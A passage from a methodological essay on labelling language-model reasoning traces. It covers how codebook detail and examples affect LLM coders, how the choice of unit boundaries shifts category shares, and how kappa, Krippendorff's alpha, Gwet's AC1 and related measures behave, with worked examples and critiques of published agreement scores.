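*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested how much written instructions affect language models' labeling. It used three codebooks that economists had written for human coders. One distinguishes promises from empty talk in messages between players of an economic game. The other two sort messages by the player's level of strategic thinking, a technical idea from game theory. The models received either the full codebook or a one-line version, with or without worked examples. The table gives the percentage of messages on which GPT 5.4 matched the human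 label.

| Instructions | Promises | Strategy, voting game | Strategy, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Full codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| One line and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

By comparison, prompt layout hardly mattered. The researchers rewrote the prompts with and without headings, as bullet points, as prose and as plain text. With the full codebook, only two of 48 comparisons across four models showed a statistically significant effect of layout, one positive and one negative. Extra reasoning didn't make up for missing instructions. On the voting game, GPT 5.4 became 11.5 points less accurate when it reasoned at length from the one-line prompt.

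Trace labels probably resemble both kinds of task. "Verification" and "planning" are ordinary words, like "promise", so a model will already have learned a meaning for them. If the results carry over, a longer definition may do little to change that meaning, and worked examples may change it much more. Distinguishing Analyze from Explore in Schoenfeld's scheme is more like the strategic-thinking tasks, because a coder has to learn the difference, and a one-line definition would be too short to teach it.

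Çelebi and Penczynski scored the models only on messages that two human coders had labelled the same way. This gave them a dependable answer to compare against, but it removed many of the borderline cases for which people write tie rules. The results therefore show that content helps with fairly clear cases, but not how much it helps with the rest.

Smaller models also gained less. On the voting game, they did best when the prompt fully defined the categories but gave little or no background on the game and the theory. So adding relevant material to a prompt doesn't always help a smaller model.

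If missing content is the problem, perhaps a machine can supply it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried this with rating tasks, such as scoring a short story for complexity from 1 to 5. Their method borrows from the repeated revision that O'Connor and Joffe recommended for human coders in 2020:

1. A reasoning model rates each item up to 16 times and writes out its reasoning. The program keeps the first attempt that matches the human rating.
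2. A language model summarises the successful reasoning into step-by-step instructions.
3. It also collects typical criticisms at each rating level and uses them to write a more detailed scoring guide.

The team tried the new codebooks on four language models. The models' average agreement with people, measured by a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with the better of two versions. Agreement among the four models, measured on a different scale, rose from 0.580 to 0.621. These gains are modest, and they are for ratings, so they may not hold for categories. The team didn't test whether the new codebooks help human coders.

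When the models rated how engaging a story was, however, the new codebook lowered their agreement with one another from 0.883 to 0.810. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old, vague instructions had let the models rely on a shared bias. This is plausible, because the models' agreement with people on the same task rose from 0.303 to 0.380, so a researcher who measured only agreement among models would have kept the worse codebook.

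Chen and colleagues automated the revision of a prompt for labelling traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash labels some traces, and a language model writes tips based on where those labels differ from the experts'. The program then combines the more successful prompts, discards the weaker ones and repeats the process. It can adjust the descriptions of categories but can't rename, add or remove them. On human-labelled traces held back for testing, the resulting prompt did better than one with a similar labelled trace as an example.

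Such a search selects for any wording that increases agreement, including a shortcut like the "wait" rule in the first section, so a researcher has to read the final prompt.

### Where one unit ends and the next begins

A codebook is of little use until the coder knows which stretch of text to label, because the choice of unit changes the measured share of checking. The invented trace ends with "Hmm, wait. The question wants the larger number, so that's 29, and 27 + 29 is indeed 56." If a team cuts this passage into clauses, one of four units is a check (25%). If it cuts the passage into sentences and applies the tie rule above, one of two is a check (50%). If it treats the passage as a single paragraph, the share is either 100% or 0%, depending on which behaviour the coder thinks is dominant.

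| Rule | What sets the boundary | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Grammar | Equations have no clauses, and "so that's 29" means little by itself. |
| Sentence | Punctuation | One sentence can do several things. |
| Paragraph or other fixed delimiter | A line break or blank line | The result depends on how the model lays out its text. |
| Change of purpose | A coder's reading | The coder has to interpret the text before cutting it. |
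| Model's choice | A language model's reading | Another model or prompt may cut elsewhere. |

Chen and colleagues made the best direct check of this choice. They cut traces at blank lines and found that 82.2% of the resulting paragraphs contained exactly one of their categories. About 16% contained two, and 2% contained more. They then also cut 100 randomly chosen traces into sentences, which raised the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3 and the share of units with a single category from 73.2% to 89.0%.

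So smaller units help, but one sentence in nine still didn't fit into a single category, and the team had 63% more units to label. The overall figure of 82.2% is also a little too reassuring, since the 100 traces started at 73.2%. A random sample of about 11,000 paragraphs should come closer to the overall figure than that, unless traces differ a great deal from one another or the labelling changed between the two analyses.

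Changing the unit also changed each category's share. Deductive Reasoning gained 6.15 percentage points because long derivations broke into many sentences, while Information Organisation lost 3.34 points. Chen and colleagues describe the distributions as broadly consistent, which is fair for a general picture of the traces. But one of their main findings is that correct traces contain more Information Organisation than incorrect ones, and in their machine labels this difference is about 1.1 points, a third of the shift caused by changing the unit. The finding could still hold, since smaller units may lower the share equally in both groups, but confirming it would require comparing correct and incorrect traces under both rules.

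### When layout decides the result

A program that splits traces at a fixed delimiter will cut the same text in the same places every time, but models format their reasoning differently. When Belkhiter and colleagues used a fixed delimiter on traces for one set of school mathematics problems, the average step was about 35 tokens long for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 46 for QwQ-32B. A label on a QwQ step therefore covered about a third more text on average.

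A worse case is Cochran (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*. Cochran measured how uncertain a model was about its answer after each step rather than labelling the steps, but this also requires a rule for where steps end. The study was preregistered: Cochran published the plan before running the main experiments. Under the plan, a program cut the reasoning at blank lines, and Cochran excluded any problem that produced fewer than two usable steps.

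On 1,319 school mathematics problems, this rule excluded none of the traces from a DeepSeek model, 0.2% of those from a Llama model, and 14.0% (185 traces) of those from a Mistral model. Cochran examined 100 of the Mistral problems and found that the model had followed the formatting instructions more literally than the others. The instructions told every model to put each step on its own line, and Mistral did so without leaving blank lines between steps. The program therefore treated the steps as one long step, and Cochran's rule excluded the trace.

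The rule also distorted traces that it didn't exclude. Mistral's traces had a median of two units when the program cut at blank lines and eight when it cut at every new line. For a Qwen model, the medians were seven and 25. If a labelling study had used the blank-line rule, each Mistral unit would have combined several steps, and a coder allowed one label per unit would have had to ignore most of them. The two models' label counts would then have differed partly because the models used blank lines differently.

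Preregistration prevented Cochran from choosing a rule to suit the results, but it didn't ensure that the rule was good. Running the splitting program on a few traces from every model and checking the number and size of the pieces would have revealed the problem with little effort.

### Letting a reader choose the boundaries

The alternative is to cut where the reasoning changes. Pardinas and colleagues had a language model divide each trace into steps using its own judgement. The model had to copy the text exactly, so a program can check whether it left anything out, but not whether the boundaries are sensible.

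The prompt also lets the model stop early if it can't fit the whole trace into one response, but tells it to cover as much as it can from the beginning. Stopping early would leave out the end of the trace, where models often recheck an answer they have already found. Long traces would then appear to contain less checking than they do.

Song and colleagues define a unit as the longest unbroken stretch of text that supports a single interpretation under their scheme of mathematical strategies. A whole attempt at a special case can therefore count as one unit, however many lines of arithmetic it takes. The 7,565 sentences in their 48 human-labelled traces formed 1,598 units, an average of nearly five sentences each.

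The drawback is that the unit boundaries now depend on the categories. Song and colleagues' prompt for their machine coder lists the strategies by name and requires the coder to justify each unit with one of them. The coder must also merge short remarks such as "Wait" and "Let me check" with the text around them. This is reasonable in a study of mathematical strategies, but anyone who reused the units to study hesitation would find many of the relevant sentences merged into larger units before labelling.

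### Measuring agreement on boundaries

When people or models choose the boundaries, a team can measure how well they agree. The simplest way is to record whether each coder started a new unit at each gap between sentences, then calculate kappa. If one coder starts a unit one sentence later than another, this counts as two disagreements, the same as if they had placed the boundaries far apart.

Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing takes into account how far apart coders place a unit's boundaries. Suppose one coder marks words 1 to 20 as a check and another marks words 1 to 15. In the original version of the measure, their disagreement is the squared distance between the starts plus the squared distance between the ends, or 0² + 5² = 25. If the second coder had marked no check there, the disagreement would have been the square of the first coder's unit length, or 20² = 400. Alpha is 1 minus the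 ratio of the total disagreement to the amount expected if the same units fell at random places.

Gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, first pairs the two coders' units so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty for a pair depends on whether the labels differ and on how far apart the boundaries are relative to the lengths of the units, so a five-word difference matters more in short units than in long ones. For the example above, the position part of the penalty is the square of (0 + 5) ÷ (20 + 15), or about 0.02. A unit with no partner adds a penalty of 1. Gamma then compares the total with the penalty for randomly rearranged units, much as alpha does.

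Many teams give all coders the same ready-made units so that coders don't have to decide where to cut the trace. This makes the labels easy to compare, but it hides some of the disagreement. Suppose one coder sees a calculation followed by a separate check, while another sees a single calculation. If both receive the passage as one unit, both may label it Implement and be scored as agreeing perfectly, even though they disagree about whether the model checked anything.

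Song and colleagues tested six language models in this way, on units that people had already cut. The best model, Grok-4.1-Fast, scored 77% on F1, a standard accuracy measure. That score covers only the labelling, but when the team analysed new traces, a model also had to find the units.

They also compared Grok's labels with those of Qwen3.5-27B on 1,370 traces from four models, and the two coders' overall mixtures of strategies were very similar (cosine similarity 0.956 out of 1). But their unit boundaries were identical in 1,033 of these traces, including every trace from three of the models, and differed in all 337 others, which came from the fourth model. Two coders working independently would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Most likely, both used the same units for three of the models. If so, most of the comparison tested whether they agree on labels for units that were already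 set. The human coders of ReasoningFlow, whose agreement scores appear in a later section, also worked from shared units.

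## How agreement is measured

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the percentage of units to which they give the same label. Coders who ignore the text will also agree some of the time, so most studies correct for chance. The usual corrections estimate chance agreement differently, and for a rare category the same labels can score 0.48 under one correction and 0.96 under another.

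### The trouble with percent agreement

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that percent agreement depends partly on the number of categories and how evenly the units fall into them. Coders who choose at random between two categories agree on half the units, but with three categories they agree on only a third. If 95% of units belong to one of two categories and coders label at random in the same proportions, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of units. On such data, 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

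Trace categories can be even more lopsided. Final answer emission made up 0.7% of the labels in Bogdan and colleagues' data, so a coder who never used that category would still match their yes-or-no decisions about it more than 99% of the time.

### Three corrections

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 have the same formula:

(A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

Chance-corrected agreement coefficients take the form (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the share of units on which the coders agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the coders agree only as often as expected by chance. The coefficients differ only in how they calculate E.

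Kappa's chance agreement, E, is the agreement expected if both coders guessed on every unit while keeping their usual proportions. If one coder gives a label to 10% of units and the other gives it to 20%, they would both choose it by chance on 2% of units (0.10 × 0.20). E is the sum of these products over all categories. For a yes/no category, E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of units that each coder marks yes.

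Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the coders showed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For plain categories, Dₒ is the share of paired labels that differ. To find Dₑ, imagine putting every label from every coder into a bag and drawing out two. Dₑ is the probability that they differ. If the bag holds n labels, of which nₖ are for category k, then Dₑ is 1 minus the sum of nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1) over the categories. The bag doesn't record who assigned which label, so alpha treats coders as interchangeable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend it as the standard measure, partly because it works with any number of coders and with missing labels.

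The statistician Kilem Gwet developed AC1 and explains the reasoning in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. Gwet assumes that coders guess only on hard units, choosing every category equally often when they do. Because the hard units can't be identified directly, Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the coders used the categories, treating an even spread as a sign of guessing. With q categories, E is the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) divided by q − 1, where πₖ is the average share of units that the coders put in category k. For a yes/no category with an average share of p, E is 2p(1 − p).

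### A worked example

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 1,000 steps is backtracking. Both coders label the same 20 steps as backtracking, each labels another 20 that the other does not, and neither labels the remaining 940.

- **Percent agreement** is (20 + 940) ÷ 1,000 = 0.96.
- **Kappa:** each coder says yes 4% of the time, so E = 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.9232. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232) = 0.48.
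- **Alpha:** the bag holds 80 yes labels and 1,920 no labels, so Dₑ = 2 × 80 × 1,920 ÷ (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.0768. Alpha is 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.0768 = 0.48.
- **AC1:** E = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768. AC1 is (0.96 − 0.0768) ÷ (1 − 0.0768) = 0.96.
- **Positive agreement** is the chance that one coder says yes to a step, given that the other did. It is 2 × 20 ÷ (40 + 40) = 0.50.

The table compares this case with a category that covers half the steps, and with two coders who each apply the category to a random 4% of steps.

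| | Rare category | Common category | Random labels, 4% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 20 | 480 | 1.6 on average |
| First coder only | 20 | 20 | 38.4 |
| Second coder only | 20 | 20 | 38.4 |
| Both no | 940 | 480 | 921.6 |
| Percent agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Alpha | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

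Kappa and alpha are nearly identical here because the two coders say yes equally often. If all 40 disagreements were steps that only the first coder labelled, the coders would also disagree about how common backtracking is. Alpha would stay at 0.479, but kappa would rise slightly, from 0.479 to 0.485. Krippendorff objects to kappa partly because it can rise in this way when the result is worse.

### Does kappa punish rare categories?

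The coders agree on 960 steps in both of the first two columns, yet kappa falls from 0.92 to 0.48. Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this pattern in 1990, and researchers still call it the kappa paradox. Gwet attributes it to E, the agreement expected by chance. An E of 0.92 would make sense if the coders were guessing on every step, but nobody has to guess whether "n + (n + 2) = 56" is backtracking. On this view, the coders reached most of their 940 shared noes by judgment, so E overstates chance agreement and makes kappa too low.

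Clinicians have run into the same problem. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) measured how well pairs of raters agreed when diagnosing personality disorders in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-authored. For schizoid personality disorder, every pair agreed on at least 88% of cases, but kappa was as low as 0.565. AC1 for the same pair was 0.757, which the researchers considered more consistent with the raw agreement.

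There is a good argument that kappa is unfair to the coders, because it depends on how common a category is as well as on how carefully they label. Suppose each coder mislabels about 2% of steps at random. The same error rate produces the second column of the table if half the steps are truly backtracking, and the first column if only 2% are.

But the labels are much worse when backtracking is rare. About 20 of the 1,000 steps are truly backtracking, and each coder finds nearly all of them but also mislabels about 20 of the other 980. About half of each coder's yes labels are wrong. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes a 2002 remark by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to reach, by any measure, in a very homogeneous population. A low kappa in such a population means that the labels are a poor guide to which steps belong to the category,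 even if the coders were careful.

The last column of the table shows the case against AC1, which gives coders who never read the text a score of 0.92. Coders who each said yes to 40 steps, but never to the same step, would score 0.91. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) traces these high scores to the chance term. The probability that two independent coders disagree is 2p(1 − p). Alpha uses this as expected disagreement, but AC1 uses it as expected agreement. As a category becomes rarer, 2p(1 − p) shrinks, so AC1 rises for the same percent agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) found the same problem in simulations. When coders independently said yes 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53, while a measure almost identical to alpha stayed near zero.

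AC1 is unhelpful even when coders behave exactly as Gwet supposes, which is a fairer test than the last column of the table because real coders don't label everything at random. Suppose both coders recognise 920 steps as obviously not backtracking and toss a coin for each of the other 80. On average, both say yes to 20 of those 80, each says yes alone to another 20, and both say no to the remaining 20. With the 920 easy steps, that makes 940 steps that both label no, as in the first column of the table. Gwet describes AC1 as the rate of agreement after removing the units on which coders agreed by luck. Removing the 40 lucky agreements leaves 920 agreements on 960 steps, or 0.96. That value is correct by Gwet's definition, but it doesn't reveal that every yes label was decided by a coin toss.

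The choice of measure depends on whether agreement that a category is absent matters. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers who inspect an aircraft against a list of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and confirming that a defect is absent is part of the job. A team that mainly wants to certify that traces contain no sign of a problem is in a similar position. Most labelling studies are done to count or examine the steps that do belong to a category, and for them a score of 0.96 on the first column would be badly misleading. Kappa or alpha is the better choice for these studies, reported alongside positive agreement.

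Kappa scores from samples with different prevalence aren't comparable. A team that got 0.48 on easy questions, where the model seldom backtracks, and 0.92 on hard ones would be wrong to conclude that its codebook suits hard questions better. AC1 also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four language models that searched company filings for the terms of debt agreements. When a change in the rule for which documents counted brought prevalence closer to one half, kappa rose for all six pairs of models, by 0.008 to 0.016, and AC1 fell for all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. The shifts are small, but whether agreement appeared to rise or fall depended on the measure.

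Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, compared agreement measures with independently established reliability. Research of this kind has found that kappa and alpha predict that reliability poorly, but the result depends on what the experimenters count as true reliability. Zhao and colleagues define it as agreement excluding chance agreement, and the dispute is about whether shared noes on easy units should count toward it.

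### One score or one per category

Most schemes have several categories, and papers often give a single figure for all of them. Suppose a scheme consists of the rare and common categories from the table, and coders answer yes or no to each. The plain average of the two kappas is 0.70. Menzner and Leidner's pooled measure, which averages observed agreement and expected agreement across the categories before combining the two, gives 0.86. A cruder method, which puts all 2,000 yes/no decisions into one table, gives 0.90, because coders also get credit for knowing that one category is more common than the other.

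Menzner and Leidner show that their pooled score is an average of the category scores, each weighted by 2p(1 − p). The weights here are 0.0768 and 0.5, so the common category counts about six and a half times as much as the rare one. Overall kappa for a scheme with one label per step is weighted in much the same way. A trace study can therefore have a high overall kappa because its coders agree about Implement, even if they rarely agree about Explore. AC1 instead gives more weight to very rare and very common categories.

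A plain average treats the categories equally, even though a rare category's score may depend on a handful of steps, and it can hide one bad score among seven good ones. It is better to list the scores separately. If a paper's conclusion is about backtracking, readers need the score for that category.

### Several labels and ordered scores

Some teams let coders give a step more than one label. Suppose a scheme has eight categories, and one coder chooses Verify and Implement for a step while the other chooses only Verify. There are three common ways to score them:

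- **Hamming agreement** counts every category as a yes/no decision. The coders match on seven of eight, or 0.88.
- **Jaccard similarity** divides the labels they share by the labels that either used, which gives one of two, or 0.50.
- **MASI** multiplies the Jaccard figure by a penalty, which is two-thirds when one coder's set contains the other's and one-third when the sets only overlap. The result here is 0.33.

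None of these corrects for chance, but alpha can use any of them, turned into a distance, as its measure of disagreement.

Adding categories that nobody uses raises Hamming agreement. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three people labelled four sentences from news articles with a list of 31 types of bias. They never used 20 of the types. AC1 was 0.90 with the full list and 0.65 without the unused types, while the pooled measure was 0.23 either way. Given how many labels the three people had assigned, AC1 on the full list couldn't have fallen below 0.83 however badly they disagreed. Four sentences are far too few to judge the bias scheme, but unused categories would have the same effect in a larger study. A paper that allows several labels should therefore report whether coders considered every category for every step.

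Ordered scores need partial credit. If coders rate from 1 to 5 how strongly a trace suggests that the model suspects a test, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of privacy labels for software, used a common set of weights:

1 − (difference between the scores ÷ largest possible difference)²

If one coder gives a trace a 4 and the other gives it a 5, their agreement is scored as 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94. A 1 and a 5 are scored as zero. With these weights, AC1 becomes AC2 and kappa becomes weighted kappa. Artstein and Poesio think weighted measures suit many labelling tasks, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret. Two coders who always differed by one point would have a percent agreement of zero and a weighted agreement of 0.94 before any correction for chance. If the study then counts the traces that scored 4 or more, the team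 should measure agreement on that yes/no decision, because a one-point difference can change whether a trace is counted.

### Where the thresholds come from

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa is from Landis and Koch, who published it in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
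| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Krippendorff's convention for alpha is stricter. Alpha should be at least 0.80, though values from 0.667 upwards allow tentative conclusions, and data below 0.667 should be rejected.

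In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) traced the 0.80 rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.8. He was describing how content analysts used their data at the time, and his remark applied only if the coders' disagreements were random. Computational linguists later adopted the number for kappa, although they used their data for a different purpose, to train programs to label text.

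To test the rule, Reidsma and Carletta created data with known correct labels, added coding errors and trained a small neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the test labels, which contained errors, even at low kappa. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test score was too high because the test labels contained the same bias. This could happen even at a kappa above 0.80 if the true pattern in the data was weak. A team therefore needs to know what its coders disagree about as well as how often.

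The two conventions can also lead to different conclusions. Lee and colleagues' kappas of 0.611 and 0.693, for example, are both "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but only the second passes the 0.667 mark. Neither convention was meant for AC1. In the worked example, agreement on the same labels would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, and Vach and Gerke argue that researchers shouldn't apply the scale to AC1.

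The minimum acceptable kappa depends on the conclusion. A kappa of 0.70 might be enough to support the finding that Explore covers 0.2% of one Phi-4 model's text and 12% of another's, unless the coders' errors favoured one of the models. It would only weakly support a difference of about one percentage point, like the one Chen and colleagues reported between correct and incorrect traces.

### How certain is the score?

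A kappa from a sample of steps is only an estimate. For the rare category in the worked example, a standard formula that treats the steps as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.62. The interval runs from "fair" to "substantial" agreement despite the 1,000 steps, because only 60 of them received a yes from any rater.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because steps from the same trace aren't independent. Models repeat themselves, and a coder who reads "Hmm, let me see" as backtracking once is likely to do so each time it recurs. Suppose the steps came from 20 traces of 50 steps each, with a correlation of just 0.05 between the coding errors within a trace. The usual formula for clustered samples would make the variance 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large, and the interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.74.

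A bootstrap accounts for the correlation between steps in the same trace without anyone having to guess its size. The researcher draws whole traces at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original. Drawing individual steps would again treat them as independent. The researcher then recalculates kappa, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With only a handful of traces, no method will give a dependable interval. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of coders, because another pair might read the codebook differently.

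Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* showed that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, is invalid for confidence intervals. Software packages including SPSS had adopted the formula.

An interval can also make a threshold easier to apply. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a teaching text, gives an example in which alpha is 0.634, with an interval from 0.618 to 0.650. The whole interval lies below the threshold of 0.667, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the shortfall. If the interval had reached 0.70, it would have been unclear whether alpha met the threshold.

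### The least a paper should report

*Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating several coefficients for any codebook that a language model will apply at scale, because a category may be common in one set of texts and rare in the next. This is good advice if the coefficients differ enough to be informative, but kappa and alpha for two coders usually don't. Calculating several also lets a team pick the most flattering one, so Menzner and Leidner want researchers to choose their main measure in advance and treat the others as checks.

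A paper that draws conclusions from labelled traces should give at least:

- the number of coders, traces and units in the agreement test, and how the team chose the traces
- percent agreement and prevalence for each category
- a chance-corrected score for each category, with the exact name of the measure, since "kappa" can mean Cohen's or Fleiss'
- positive agreement for every category that appears in the findings
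- a confidence interval that allows for steps from the same trace

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports in one sentence that one person labelled a blind random sample of 100 items and agreed with the study's machine coder at a kappa of 0.94.

When two coders give each step one label, the most useful addition to a reported agreement coefficient is a table that sets one coder's labels against the other's. For a scheme with eight categories, the table has 64 numbers, which fit easily in an appendix. Readers can use it to calculate any of the coefficients and see which categories the coders confused.

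## How well human coders agree

Published agreement scores for people who independently label the same reasoning traces range from about 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most would meet Krippendorff's 0.667 threshold for tentative conclusions. But the teams used different coders, units and scoring rules, and these differences can affect a score as much as the codebook's quality does.

### Labelling steps and the links between them

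*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ReasonOps, reports the highest scores. Its scheme represents a trace as a network. Coders assign each step one of eight types, such as Planning, Reasoning or Reflection. They also draw links from earlier steps to later ones and give each link one of 14 labels. For example, an "execute" link runs from a plan to the step that carries it out.

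Four of the authors coded 31 traces of QwQ-32B-Preview answering questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two of them coded each trace independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for step types (1,657 steps) and 0.919 for links between steps (122,630 pairs).

The coders drew mostly the same links, which is surprising because finding the earlier steps that a step depends on sounds harder than naming its type. In the traces that the team later labelled by machine, each step had 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links on average. At that rate, 97% or 98% of the pairs in the human study would have no link. Because "no link" counts as a label, percent agreement would be close to 100% almost regardless of how well the coders did. Alpha largely corrects for this. By a rough calculation, the alpha of 0.919 corresponds to about 350 to 525 mismatched pairs, compared with 2,200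 to 3,300 links.

However, the coders had two advantages. One of the authors had already cut the traces into steps, so the coders didn't have to decide where each step began. They had also helped write the scheme. The scores therefore show that the designers understand their categories in the same way, but they are weaker evidence that a stranger could learn the categories from the written guide. The coders then discussed their differences and revised the guidelines, so the scores apply to an earlier version.

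Most disagreements about step types were over whether a step was Reasoning or something else. In one sentence, the model wrote that a point Z was a midpoint, so the midpoint formula would give the position of X. One coder labelled this Reasoning and another Planning. Both labels are defensible, since the sentence contains both an inference that the formula applies and a plan to use it. ReasoningFlow allows a sentence to be split when its clauses serve different functions, but the coders received this one as a single step and had to choose one label. The choice also affects the links, because an "infer" link starts from Reasoning and an "execute" link starts from Planning.

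In their comparison table, Lee and colleagues mark two of the five earlier schemes as checked by several human annotators. These are Thought Anchors, by Bogdan and colleagues, and PARC, which links each step to the steps it relies on. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' statement that none of the earlier work on the structure of traces tested its scheme for agreement. The table does support the narrower claim in its caption, that only ReasoningFlow labels both steps and links in detail and also tests agreement.

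Earlier studies outside research on structure had also tested agreement between coders. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) each had two people label the same traces independently.

### When a unit can have several labels

Wang and colleagues studied traces in which a model answered factual and school science questions. Two PhD students labelled 775 steps from 100 traces, choosing one or two of 15 labels for each step. One student took about 9 hours and the other about 12. The team scored the students' agreement under two rules, which the table illustrates with invented cases.

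| First coder | Second coder | Label sets must match | One set may contain the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Retrieval | Agree | Agree |
| Retrieval | Retrieval and Backtracking | Disagree | Agree |
| Retrieval and Framing | Retrieval and Backtracking | Disagree | Disagree |
| Retrieval | Backtracking | Disagree | Disagree |

The students agreed on 51.3% of steps under the first rule and 83.4% under the second. Cohen's kappa was 0.508 and 0.832.

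The second rule is generous because it counts the second row of the table as full agreement. The gap between the two percentages means that on 32.1% of steps, or about 249, one student chose a single label and the other chose that label plus another. If the extra label was Backtracking, only one student's count of backtracking would go up, but the step would still count as full agreement. Jaccard similarity would give each of these steps half credit.

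Under this rule, coders can also raise their agreement by leaving labels out. In the third row, the coders share one label and differ on the other, which counts as disagreement. If the first coder had written only Retrieval, the row would have counted as agreement, even though that coder would have recorded less of what the step does. One of the students did tend to give each step a single dominant label.

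Wang and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that they use the labels to estimate how often one kind of reasoning follows another. They treat a smaller label set as a less detailed description of the same state, which is reasonable if the shared label is the important one. For a study that counts how often each behaviour occurs, the score of 0.508 is more relevant.

There is also a problem with the chance correction. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives (A − κ) ÷ (1 − κ), where A is the observed agreement and κ is kappa. For the two students, this is about 1% under both rules. It should be higher under the second rule, which accepts every pair of label sets that matches exactly and many that don't.

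Rounding makes the students' figures hard to check, but the same paper compares three pairs of machine coders after merging the 15 labels into four broad groups. The implied chance agreement for these pairs is 0.27, 0.20 and 0.25, and each pair has the same value under the exact-match rule and the looser rule. The team seems to have calculated chance agreement for exact matches and reused it for the looser rule.

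Coders can choose from 120 label sets, made up of 15 single labels and 105 pairs. If they chose at random, their choices would be identical 0.8% of the time and pass the looser rule 3.8% of the time. Real labels are much less evenly distributed, with retrieval alone making up a quarter of the labels in the team's training data. If one coder always gave one label and the other always gave two, in roughly those proportions, they would pass the looser rule by chance about 24% of the time, and kappa would be 0.78 rather than 0.832. The mistake therefore matters much less than the choice of rule, which changes kappa by more than 0.3.

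Halim and colleagues also allowed several labels per unit, but their unit was the whole trace. They had five open-weight models write Python code for 230 tasks, which produced 1,150 traces. Two coders, each with more than five years of programming experience, read 725 traces without a fixed list and grouped what they found into categories. The coders then separately applied those categories to the other 425 traces, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71.

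Testing on traces that hadn't shaped the categories was a good decision. The coders could also mark a trace that fitted no category as "Pending", which led the team to add a fifteenth label, Style Check, after the test. But before the test, these coders had built the scheme together and settled their disagreements over 725 traces with an arbitrator's help, practice that a newcomer with the written definitions would not have had.

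Whole-trace labels also hide disagreements about where something happens. Suppose two coders mark a trace as containing Ambiguity Recognition, meaning that the model noticed an ambiguity in the task, but one bases this on the fifth sentence and the other on the fortieth. They agree on the whole-trace label, but if they had labelled each sentence, they would have disagreed on both the fifth and the fortieth.

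Cohen's kappa is also designed for one label per unit, so a team that allows several has to adapt it. If the team treats each combination of labels as a separate category, coders who agree on five labels and differ on a sixth get no credit. If it treats each label as a yes/no question and pools the answers, the coders get credit for the five and for every label neither of them used. A kappa of 0.71 would therefore be more impressive under the first method.

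### Who does the coding

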